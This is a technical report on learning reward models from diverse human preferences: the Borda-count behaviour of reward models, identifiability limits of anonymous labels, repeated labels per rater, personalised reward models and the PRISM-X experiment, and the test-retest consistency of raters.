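Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell found that a reward model ranks responses by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, rather than by average reward. In this setting, a response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

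*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) restates the proof for direct preference optimization, and the same reasoning applies to reward models. Training adjusts each response's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives it is compared with, equals its actual win rate. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so a response that wins more often must end up with a higher score, whatever people's reasons for choosing it.

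In one example, there are three equally common types of reader. The first strongly prefers long summaries, the second strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for readers who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for readers who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for readers who like medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
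| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Two of the three types of reader prefer a medium summary to a short one 73% of the time, and the third type does so 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. The percentages are the same against a long summary. A reward model trained on unlimited labels would therefore rank medium summaries first, even though they have the lowest average reward and only one type of reader likes them best, by a slight margin.

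The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the dataset. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types of user disagree about two responses, and raising a third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. More labels wouldn't prevent this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number of them.

To see how often this could matter, the researchers took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each answer option. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions (20%) and the winner for 136. The researchers converted survey answers into rewards, so these percentages don't carry over to chatbot responses, but they do show that the problem can also arise with real survey data.

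According to the review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the Borda result holds exactly only when the true probabilities for all pairs are known and every response can receive any score independently of the others. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons per prompt and must generalise from one prompt to another, so they follow the Borda count only approximately. Another survey, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), notes that they also inherit the rule's known failures. For example, the Borda count may reject an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

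### What anonymous labels cannot identify

Shirali and colleagues prove (Proposition 5.1) that no training method can reliably learn the ranking of responses by average reward without information about who gave which label. The result applies when there are at least two responses and two types of user, and choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards.

In the wavering population from the opening example, A gets 70% of the votes and leads by an average of 0.85 points, since σ(0.85) is 0.7. In another population, 80% of people favour A by 1.95 points and 20% favour B by 10. The large group picks A 87.5% of the time and the small group almost never does, so A again gets 70% of the votes, but the average reward now favours B by 0.44 points. A method that uses only one vote per person has to give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about which option has the higher average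 reward in one of them.

The published proof extends this idea. It takes any population, multiplies all its rewards by 100, and mixes it into a population 100 times as large in which everyone else is indifferent. The average reward stays the same, but 99% of the labels are now coin flips. Raising both factors together brings the labels arbitrarily close to an even split. The same is true for a population with the opposite ranking, so a method with a fixed number of labels would have to produce opposite rankings from practically the same data.

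Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost when each person gives only one comparison. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and a parameter β sets how decisively people choose. With β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. At this β, for every possible method there is some population in which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average utility. This is a worst case, and methods should do better on ordinary populations.

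Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to standard reward modelling even if each person gives many comparisons. Standard training adds up the labels without regard to who gave them, so a second label from the same person has no special use. Collecting rater identifiers therefore helps only if the training method uses them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method that weights labels by who gave them. When each person's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, this weighting is enough, in principle, to make the reward model match any chosen average of people's preferences.

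Anonymous labels can be enough if people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, as Aouad and colleagues assume. For every person who likes a response more than average, another then likes it less by the same amount, and the response that wins the majority of votes also has the higher average reward. Their method trains on which response wins and ignores the margin. On simulated people based on real ones, it disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for standard training, even though the simulation didn't impose symmetry.

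Symmetry is a reasonable starting assumption for a taste such as length, but it is less plausible when a minority finds a response offensive and the majority barely minds it. The population in which 20% favour B by 10 points is an example, and a majority rule would choose A there too. One label per person can't show whether the assumption holds, because it reveals only the average of p, not how p varies between people.

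### How a second label from the same person helps

Shirali and colleagues then ask for less. Instead of the exact ranking, they try to correct the shrinkage approximately. If d is the difference in reward for one person and d̄ is its average, the share of votes is approximately

σ(d̄) + ½ σ″(d̄) × variance of d

Standard training uses only σ(d̄). The added term accounts for the variance between people, and σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends at the average. A developer needs to know the variance to use the correction.

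Proposition 5.2 shows that anonymous labels also fail to reveal how much people differ, at least for methods that minimise a sum of per-label penalties, as most practical training does. When each label comes from a different, unidentified person, the only feature of the population that affects the expected penalty is the overall share of votes. The wavering and divided populations have the same share, so the method would estimate the same variance for both.

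Lemma 5.3 gets around this with pairs of labels from the same person. Two probabilities are needed for each comparison:

- J₁ is the probability that one person, asked twice, picks response 2 both times.
- J₂ is the probability that the person picks response 2 and then response 1.

Together these cover every case in which the person picks response 2 the first time, so J₁ + J₂ is simply the share of votes for response 2. J₁ is the average of p², where p is now a person's probability of picking response 2. The variance of p is therefore

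J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

If response 2 gets 70% of the votes, the wavering population has J₁ = 0.49 and J₂ = 0.21, so the variance is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. The divided population has J₁ = 0.70 and J₂ = 0, so the variance is 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21, as before.

This part is exact, but it gives the variance of choice probabilities, and the correction needs the variance of rewards. Shirali and colleagues convert the first into the second by dividing by the squared slope of the curve at the average difference, which works well only when people are fairly similar. For a bell curve with an average of 1, the conversion gives 0.86 when the true variance is 1, but about 2.3 when it is 4. The corrected formula for the vote share has the same weakness. With a variance of 1, it predicts 68.6% when the true share is 69.7%, but with a variance of 4, it overcorrects, predicting 55% when the true share is 64.8%.

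The lemma also requires a person's two answers to be independent once their type is fixed, an assumption the paper leaves implicit. Memory of an earlier answer would break this independence. Suppose everyone in the wavering population sees the same comparison twice, and 40% of them remember their first answer and repeat it. J₁ rises from 0.49 to 0.574, and the formula gives a variance of 0.084 even though people in this population don't differ at all.

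But Shirali and colleagues' method doesn't need anyone to see the same comparison twice. They train another model on pairs of different comparisons judged by the same person, to predict how likely one person is to choose a given response in each. The developer then gives this model a comparison paired with itself. This avoids the memory problem, but the estimate depends on how well the model generalises. It should capture tastes that show up across many comparisons, such as a preference for short answers. It will probably miss reactions to a single item, such as the nurse's reaction to an answer about insulin, because that person's other labels don't reflect them.

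### What more labels per person add

Two labels are enough to measure the variance of p, but not always enough to find the average reward. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many are. They use the fact that one person's reward difference can be written as an endless sum. With q = 1 − p,

ln(p/q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

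The probability that a person picks A three times in a row is p³, so three labels from each person are enough to estimate the third term in the series for the reward difference, even though they are too few to estimate any one person's p well. Averaging each term over many people and adding the averages then gives the average reward difference. For people with p = 0.7, the true difference is 0.85. One label each recovers 0.40 of it, two recover 0.60 and five recover 0.80. Firmer preferences need more labels. At p = 0.95, five labels recover 2.0 of the true 2.9.

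Because the remaining terms shrink quickly, the number of labels needed from each person grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where gap is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. Each halving of the gap adds a roughly constant number of labels per person. A more obvious method, which estimates each person's reward difference separately, caps it at the largest value allowed and averages the results, can need four times as many. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

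Most people don't have to give the full number of labels. In one method, the computer draws a random number of repeats for each person, usually a small one, and gives extra weight to later answers to make up for the people who stopped earlier. In simulations with five models, this took between 1 and 2.24 labels on average. The proofs assume that preferences have limited strength and that every repeat is an independent choice. The second assumption is doubtful when someone is looking at the same two responses for the fifth time.

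Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, study how to recover the whole distribution of p. Their example is a large set of coins, each with its own unknown bias. If someone flips every coin twice and the four outcomes are about equally common, nearly all the coins must be fair, because biased coins would land the same way twice more often. Yet two flips are far too few to show the bias of any single coin. Similarly, a developer can learn how a population varies without learning much about any of its members.

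If p is the probability that a person picks A, t labels per person reveal only the first t moments of the distribution of p across people, which are the averages of p, p², p³, up to pᵗ. Very different populations can share several moments. Suppose half of the people in one population pick A 30% of the time and the other half pick it 70% of the time. In another population, 84% of people choose at random with equal odds, 8% always pick A and 8% never do. With two labels per person, 58% of people in each population give the same answer both times. The populations also look the same with three labels. With four, the share who give the same answer every time is 24.8% in the first and 26.5% in the second, so it would take thousands of people to detect the difference.

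Tian and colleagues measure error as the average distance people would have to move along the scale from 0 to 1 to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With enough people, the best possible error is proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of labels per person. Using each person's own percentage gives an error proportional to 1/√t. Going from four labels per person to 16 therefore halves the error with that approach and cuts it to a quarter with the better methods. However, the number of people that Tian and colleagues' method requires grows exponentially with t.

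Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, find the same limit using maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method that chooses the distribution that makes the observed answers most likely. They trace the problem to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to know how ability varied among people who had each taken a short test. Raters, like Lord's test-takers, can each answer several different questions. To learn how people vary in their taste for long answers, a developer can treat a rater's choice on any well-matched pair of a long and a short response as another measurement of the same preference.

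### When people differ in many ways

So far, this report has described each person by a single number, such as how often they choose A or the longer response. Real raters may also differ in their preferences about tone, detail, caution and much else. If they do, the number of labels needed from each rater depends on how many dimensions their preferences vary along.

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, represent every item as a point in d-dimensional space. Each person has an ideal point in that space and prefers whichever item is closer to it. They aim to learn, from many people's choices, a measure of distance that is the same for everyone. Under this measure, for example, a small change in tone might matter as much as a large change in length.

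Their Theorem 3 shows that if each person gives d or fewer comparisons, the data can reveal nothing about the shared measure of distance, even with infinitely many people, and even if they report exactly how much more they like one item than the other. Each new person adds d unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point. With d or fewer answers, some ideal point will always fit them, whatever measure of distance one assumes.

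Earlier work by Canal and colleagues showed that in d dimensions, a little more than d comparisons per person is enough in principle. In ten dimensions, the shared measure has 55 unknown numbers. If people report exact strengths of preference and give 11 answers each, ten of each person's answers go to locating their ideal point. Only one is left to help determine the shared measure, so at least 55 people are needed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, like those in which language models represent text, no rater could give enough answers.

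The impossibility holds for items scattered through the space with no pattern, but real items may have more structure. Recipes might differ in only a few respects, and pieces of code in a few others. If a group of items varies in only r dimensions, a person who makes slightly more than r comparisons within that group can contribute information about those dimensions. Wang and colleagues combine what different people reveal about different groups to recover the whole measure. This works only if the groups together cover enough combinations of dimensions.

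*Preference Completion* relies on a different kind of structure. In this 2015 paper, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, assume that everyone's scores are mixtures of r basic patterns of taste. They show that the number of comparisons needed from each person is then about

r × (1 + number of items / number of people)

apart from logarithmic factors, which can be large in practice. If there are many more people than items, this is close to r. If each person brings new items, it is much higher.

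The formula helps explain why shared prompts are valuable. In PRISM, people rated responses from their own conversations, about 46 each, so the formula gives roughly 47 comparisons per person for every pattern of taste, while the median participant supplied 19. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has 2,582 shared prompts with four responses each, or about 10,300 items for 3,603 people, so the formula gives about four comparisons per person for every pattern. The formula treats items as unrelated, but a reward model takes the text as input and can generalize from one response to similar ones, so PRISM's comparisons should be more informative than this calculation suggests.

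### One session can supply linked labels

These results all require several labels that the developer can link to one person. Fresh raters can supply those in a single session, so they don't have to come back another day.

Suppose a developer with the same budget of 12,000 labels wants to know how much people vary in their taste for long answers. Collecting two labels from each of 6,000 people would provide information about this, while collecting one label from each of 12,000 people would provide none. If people's true rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the 6,000 pairs would estimate that standard deviation with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The estimate of the average would be slightly less precise, because the design effect of 1.05 makes the 12,000 labels worth about 11,400 independent ones. Using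 half as many people would also save 1,000 hours of reading instructions.

Using different comparisons for the two labels keeps people from repeating remembered answers, but impatience that lasted only an afternoon would still be mistaken for a lasting preference. The developer would have to ask the same people again on another day to find out how much of the 11 points remains.

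## Whether linking labels to individuals has improved models

A developer who links labels to individuals can train a model that responds differently to different people. Whether those people get better responses depends partly on how much they differ.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) illustrates the possible gain with a guessing game in which a system picks one of two responses for a random user. Without information about the user, its best strategy is to pick the response most people prefer. Given the user's own probability of preferring each response, it can pick that user's likely favourite, which is never worse on average. In the divided population from the previous section, where 70% of people always prefer A and 30% never do, this information raises the success rate from 70% to 100%. In the wavering population, where everyone picks A with probability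 0.7, the rate stays at 70%.

When tastes differ only moderately, knowing each person's taste perfectly adds little. In the earlier length example, people picked the longer response 60% of the time on average, and individual rates had a standard deviation of 11 points. Giving everyone the longer response would match their choice 60% of the time. Giving each person the length they usually pick would match about 62% of the time, if individual rates follow a bell curve. A model that adapts to many tastes at once could gain more, but it would have to learn all of them from each person's labels.

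### How a model uses a rater identifier

Most personalised reward models describe each person as a mixture of a few shared components, like the basic patterns of taste in *Preference Completion*. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a "low-rank" reward model that gives each response several scores instead of one. Each person has a set of weights that add up to 1, and the weighted sum of a response's scores is its reward for that person. Suppose one component gives response A two points and B none, while another gives A none and B one. For someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A's reward is 1.6 and B's is 0.2. With the weights reversed, A's reward is 0.4 and B's is 0.8.

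Training learns the components from everyone's labels, without anyone deciding in advance what they mean. The rater identifier determines whose weights each label adjusts. For a new person, the developer keeps the components fixed and estimates only the weights, so a few labels may be enough. *PAL* (2024) instead gives each person an ideal point, as Wang and colleagues do, and builds it as a mixture of shared prototypes.

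In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use no reward model. They use P-DPO, a personalised form of direct preference optimization (DPO). In the version that Kirk and colleagues later used for PRISM-X, each person has ten weights over ten shared components. The weighted sum is a vector, a block of numbers placed before the prompt. It takes up the space of ten tokens (words or parts of words) but doesn't spell out actual words. For people whose labels it has never had, the model uses a generic vector.

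P-DPO calculates the DPO penalty twice for each label, once with the rater's own vector and once with the generic one:

loss = α × penalty(own vector) + (1 − α) × penalty(generic vector)

For a vector v, the penalty is

−ln σ(β × [ln(Pᵥ(chosen)/P₀(chosen)) − ln(Pᵥ(rejected)/P₀(rejected))])

Here Pᵥ is the probability that the model in training writes a response when given v, P₀ is the original model's probability, and β controls how far training can move the model. Kirk and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5. Suppose that, with the rater's own vector, the chosen response is now four times as likely as under the original model and the rejected response is half as likely. The penalty is then 0.30. If, with the generic vector, the chosen response is only 1.5 times as likely and the rejected response is unchanged, the penalty is 0.60. The loss is the average of the two penalties, 0.45.

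The generic half of the loss trains the model on everyone's labels, as ordinary DPO would, so that the model also works for people who gave no labels. Without rater identifiers, a developer could train only this half.

### The PRISM-X experiment

Kirk and colleagues tested P-DPO on the people whose labels had trained it. About two years after giving their ratings, 530 participants from 52 countries returned, and each compared four models without knowing which was which. The base model was Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B. The personalised model was the base model trained with P-DPO, and the pooled model was the base model trained with ordinary DPO on the PRISM labels. The prompted model was an 8B or 70B Llama given a written description of the participant, which contained either demographic details alone or those details plus the participant's stated preferences and a summary of their past choices.

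Each participant held conversations in four domains: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each domain, they wrote one opening message, saw a response from each of four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first-turn choices | Odds of first-turn choice, relative to base | Same odds, controlling for length | Rating, relative to base | Same rating, controlling for length |
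|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.14 | +5.78 | +3.26 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.02 | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.98 | −3.61 | −1.96 |

Training on human preferences clearly helped, but most of the improvement came without using identifiers. The personalised model's average rating was only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's (standard error 0.68). The difference in first-turn choices was borderline significant (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple comparisons). In the rankings, the personalised model beat the pooled one an estimated 51% of the time (95% interval 49% to 53%). In a hypothetical auction, participants were willing to pay about ten cents more per week for the personalised model.

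Even the 1.46-point gap between the two models' estimated ratings depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message instead of a response, and the pooled model had more of these failures than the others. The main analysis adjusts statistically for errors. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped every trial with an error, the gap shrank to about 0.7 points, and when they dropped every participant who had seen an error, it shrank to about 0.4. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero with this many participants. Both models' advantage over the base model remained in all of these checks.

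### How much length explains

First responses averaged 306 characters for the base model, about 355 for the personalised and pooled models, and 262 for the prompted model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. With length held constant, the pooled model's first-turn advantage over the base model almost disappeared, as did the prompted model's disadvantage. The prompted model's poor result is therefore weak evidence about written profiles in general. Kirk and colleagues expect that better prompts and stronger models would probably do better.

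Length doesn't explain the first-turn gap between the personalised and pooled models, because their opening responses were about equally long. The personalised model's odds were about 11% higher than the pooled model's before adjusting for length and 12% higher after. For whole conversations, however, the adjustment halves the rating gap to 0.72 points, and the two models' odds of ranking first become equal. The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since people may also talk longer to a model they like.

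Kirk and colleagues suggest that adapting to individuals has benefits beyond longer text, because the personalised model still beat the base model after the length adjustment. But the pooled model, which used no information about individuals, also kept an advantage over the base model in ratings and rankings. A better test would run the personalised model with each participant's own vector, the generic vector and another participant's vector. The experiment didn't make this comparison, so some of the small gap between the personalised and pooled models could come from other differences between P-DPO and ordinary DPO.

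### Possible reasons for the small gap

The pooled model's success supports the idea that people's tastes are mostly shared, but the model would also do well if it could infer differences in taste from what people write. Someone who writes in short fragments may want a short reply, and a model can learn that from pooled labels without knowing who the person is. Kirk and colleagues point out that participants who returned to the same topics in the same style would make that inference easier.

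The wellbeing conversations are a partial check because the original data did not cover that domain. If the pooled model had relied on recognising familiar topics, personal vectors should have helped more there. There is little sign of this, as the rating gap was about 1.6 points for wellbeing and 1.4 in the other domains. But people's writing style could still reveal their tastes on a new topic. To separate shared tastes from tastes visible in the prompt, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same prompts.

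Each person may also have given too few labels. The median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons, from which P-DPO estimated ten weights, and training went through the data only once. Kirk and colleagues did not experimentally vary the number of labels per person, so with 100 labels each, the gap might grow or stay the same.

A weak method would give the same result. P-DPO can learn an individual's preference if that preference is strong enough. Li and colleagues took the ten workers with the most labels in a dataset of Reddit summaries and replaced their real choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three, which is the shortest possible output. This doesn't show that P-DPO can find a slight preference in 19 ordinary comparisons. Apart from P-DPO, PRISM-X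 used individual labels only to give some participants' prompted models a summary of the participant's past choices. That comparison is hard to interpret because the prompted models gave short responses.

Finally, the labels may have captured moods or passing preferences. When participants saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still fitted. This suggests that their broad wishes were stable, but a person can keep the same principles and still choose differently between two responses. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, which could have changed what they expected. Testing the same model soon after the original ratings and again two years later would show how much its performance declines over time.

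PRISM-X therefore separates the benefit of preference training in general from the extra benefit of P-DPO, which is small. It doesn't show whether that extra benefit is small because of the people, the number or stability of their labels, or the method.

### Predicting choices from a few labels

Personalised reward models have produced larger gains in predicting which existing response a person chose. Bose and colleagues compared their low-rank model with PAL and an ordinary pooled reward model on real and simulated people. The table shows how accurately each model predicted new people's choices, given a few of their labels.

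| Test | New people | Labels from each | Pooled | PAL | Low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per training worker | 20 real | 50 | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per training worker | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM, very different users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
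| PersonalLLM, similar users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

The PRISM result looks hard to reconcile with PRISM-X. On PRISM, four labels from a new person raised accuracy by ten points over the pooled model, but in PRISM-X a model trained on many more labels per person barely beat its pooled counterpart.

Part of the explanation may be that the pooled model in the PRISM test was weak. It had to learn 4,096 numbers from about 2,500 comparisons, whereas the pooled model in PRISM-X had several times as much data and could adjust much more of the language model. The Reddit results are consistent with this. With 100 labels from each of the 20 training workers, the low-rank model beat the pooled one by 6.2 points on new workers. With 150, the advantage was 2.4 points, mainly because the pooled model had improved. About 2,000 training labels per worker were available, and using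 them all might have reduced the advantage further. But the low-rank model has even more numbers to learn than the pooled one, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain its success on PRISM. Its accuracy also rose as new people supplied more labels, which suggests that the personal weights do contribute.

Timing is another difference. Each PRISM participant gave all their labels in one task, so the low-rank model may have gained some accuracy by picking up on passing moods, which wouldn't help it predict the same person's preferences two years later. The tasks also differ, and a model that can predict which of two responses someone prefers may not be able to write one they like better.

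Later studies of real raters have similar limits. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new people, uses data from 1,287 PRISM participants with about six conversations each and 40 workers who judged summaries, with about 3,750 labels each. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a model that needs three of a person's earlier choices to write an analysis of their preferences before it scores responses. The model was tested on data from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM participants.

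Those test users come from a benchmark in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), with a median of seven labelled pairs per Arena user and 22 per PRISM participant. The paper started with 13,383 Arena users and kept about 1%. It required at least five pairs per person, used a language model to select prompts where personal taste might matter, and kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. This filtering makes the benchmark a good test of whether a method can find differences in taste, but the results can't show how much personalisation would help an average user.

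### Simulated people and real ones

Many of the other tests use simulated people. *CoPL* (2025) gives each simulated user about eight labels when there are two groups of users with different preferences, and about 16 when there are four. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated preferences. In such tests, researchers decide how much users differ and usually keep each user's preferences stable. High accuracy shows that a method can recover those differences, but it doesn't show that real people differ in the same ways.

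Simulated judges can also rate a personalised language model higher than real people do. Before PRISM-X, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate PRISM participants and compare P-DPO with ordinary DPO. The three versions of P-DPO won 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, whereas P-DPO later won 51% with real participants. The results aren't fully comparable, because the earlier test counted ties as wins for both sides and included people whose labels the model didn't have.

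Kirk and colleagues tested this kind of simulation by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. It picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time when given that person's four actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulations recovered the broad order of the four models, but the version that used the real conversations put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one. Simulated judges are therefore unreliable for measuring a gap as small as the one in PRISM-X.

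Two other studies asked real people to judge new responses. *FSPO* (2025) gave a model trained on synthetic preferences a fixed set of labels from each participant. The participants then compared the model's answers to new questions with a baseline's. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) chooses which pairs to show a new user based on what is still unknown about that user's weights. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they generated a large pool of varied responses and picked the one that best fitted each person. Any advantage over an ordinary GPT-4o response could therefore come partly from having more responses to choose from.

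The PRISM-X data could help explain why the low-rank model did much better than P-DPO. Researchers could estimate each participant's weights from their 2023 labels, then use those weights to predict the participant's first-turn choices in 2025. If the weights predicted the old choices well but the new ones poorly, unstable preferences would be a likely reason. If they predicted both well, the labels would contain lasting information about individuals that P-DPO had not captured.

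## How consistent a rater is from one session to the next

A personalised model can predict people's future choices only if those choices are fairly stable. The most direct check is retest agreement, the share of repeated comparisons that people answer the same way both times.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently people judge chatbot responses from one session to the next. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. A model had written both answers, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

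| First judgement | Repeats | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| One answer much better | 46 | 34 (73.9%) |
| One answer slightly better | 29 | 17 (58.6%) |
| All | 75 | 51 (68.0%) |

Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, but with so few repeats the difference could be due to chance. The overall figure is also imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from 57% to 79% if the 75 repeats were independent, and it should be wider because the repeats come from only ten people.

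For each participant, a language model had picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which the personal facts changed the answer most, so the differences were probably easier to see than in typical comparisons. All 75 first judgements expressed a preference, although the scale included "about the same". The data therefore include no pairs that a participant first found equal, which participants might have judged least consistently. On the other hand, a participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so the share who switched sides may be below 32%.

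### Agreement by chance

Someone who picks at random between two responses will match their own earlier answer half the time, so 68% is less impressive than it sounds. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes a simple correction called Bennett's S:

S = (agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of possible answers. S is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. With two possible answers, 68% agreement gives an S of 0.36.

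The correction assumes that a guesser picks each answer equally often. That is reasonable for "left or right" if the organizers shuffle the sides, but not for a question with one very common answer. A rater who calls 90% of responses harmless without reading them will give the same answer in both sessions 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, accounts for this by calculating chance agreement from how often each answer occurs.

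The memory study gave raters a third option, "about the same", which affects the corrected agreement. Raters chose it in 18% of judgements in the full dataset. Random repeats with that share of ties would match a first preference 41% of the time, which would raise the corrected agreement from 0.36 to 0.46.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Retest agreement limits how well any model can predict single labels. If a rater picks A with probability p each time, and the two answers are independent, then

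retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The best possible model of this rater predicts A every time and is right 80% of the time.

In practice, some comparisons are closer than others. An average agreement of 68% could also come from a rater who never wavers on 36% of comparisons and flips a coin on the other 64%. The best possible accuracy is then only 68%, since half of the coin flips will go against any prediction. Other mixtures fall between these two cases, so an agreement of 68% means that no model can average above about 80%, and the true limit may be as low as 68%. For any rate of agreement, the upper limit is

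(1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 74% gives a limit of 85%, and an agreement of 90% gives 95%.

The reward model in the memory study predicted 72.8% of choices on pairs where the participant had found one answer much better. Participants repeated such choices 73.9% of the time, which puts the upper limit on the model's accuracy at about 85%. But with only 46 repeats, the limit could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%, which is too wide a range to tell how much the model could improve.

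The same caution applies to the PRISM results in the previous section, where reward models predicted between 59% and 71% of new people's choices. PRISM participants didn't judge the same responses again on a later day, so the data can't show whether those figures are close to the limit or far from it.

The ceiling applies only to single labels. If the rater's inconsistency is random, a model can still learn from enough labels how often the rater picks A, which is all the Bradley-Terry formula requires.

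### How memory inflates agreement

The accuracy ceiling also looks too high when raters remember their first answers. If 40% of raters repeat a remembered answer and the others agree with themselves 68% of the time, overall agreement rises to 81%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 89% instead of 80%.

*Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) reviews earlier experiments on how long respondents remember their answers. In one, about 70% of respondents gave the same answer again after nine minutes, and about 40% did so after two weeks. In another, 61% of answers matched after about 20 minutes. These percentages don't carry over to a choice between two responses, where even guessing would match 50% of the time, but they suggest that repeating a question within one session is a poor test of consistency.

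People can also give the same answer twice because they still hold the same opinion, or by chance. To separate these causes from memory, researchers ask respondents whether they remember their earlier answer and then ask them to repeat it. If 60% of those who say they remember get it right, and 35% of the others do, the 25-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect of memory. This estimate may be too high, because people with firm opinions may be more likely to say they remember and to give the same answer again.

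Rettig and Struminskaya used this method in a German online panel. Members answered two questions about the environment on a scale from 0 to 10 and tried to repeat their answers four months later. Some still remembered their answers, but far fewer than in experiments within a single survey. The researchers concluded that memory causes little error after four months or more.

Respondents remembered extreme answers best. Rettig, Höhne and Blom (2022), in *Memory Effects*, found the same within one survey. Neither study found a difference in memory between experienced and new panel members, so a standing panel may need gaps between repeat ratings as long as any other panel does.

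The evidence is mixed on how much memory affects repeated answers after days or weeks. The 40% who repeated their answer after two weeks may include many who remembered it. But in an older experiment that Rettig and Struminskaya describe, encouraging or discouraging people from reusing their earlier answers made almost no difference after 17 to 25 days. Raters who have seen hundreds of similar comparisons in between probably forget sooner than survey respondents. If some of the ten people in the memory study remembered their choices after three days, the group would have been less than 68% consistent without that memory.

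### How rarely researchers measure it

Researchers often report retest agreement in medicine but very rarely in language technology. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the field's main archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported it. Many of the other papers had no reason to report it, but 56 is still very few. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation.

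Even these papers contain little evidence about consistency between sessions. Fifteen don't include enough detail to work out the time before the repeat, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Two compared gaps of different lengths, ranging from a week to a month in one and from a few minutes to a few days in the other. In both, consistency fell as the gap grew, which could mean that people forgot their answers, changed their minds or both.

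Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they recruited crowdworkers for four labeling tasks and asked them to label the same items again two weeks later. Sixteen of the 30 people who started completed everything.

| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with oneself after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its tone positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
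| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People agreed with themselves only slightly more than they agreed with others. When rating offensiveness, two different people disagreed 31.7% of the time, while one person's two answers differed 25.6% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues' formula attributes only the 6.1-point gap to stable differences between people. A researcher who collected one label per person might have mistaken the full 31.7% for differences of opinion.

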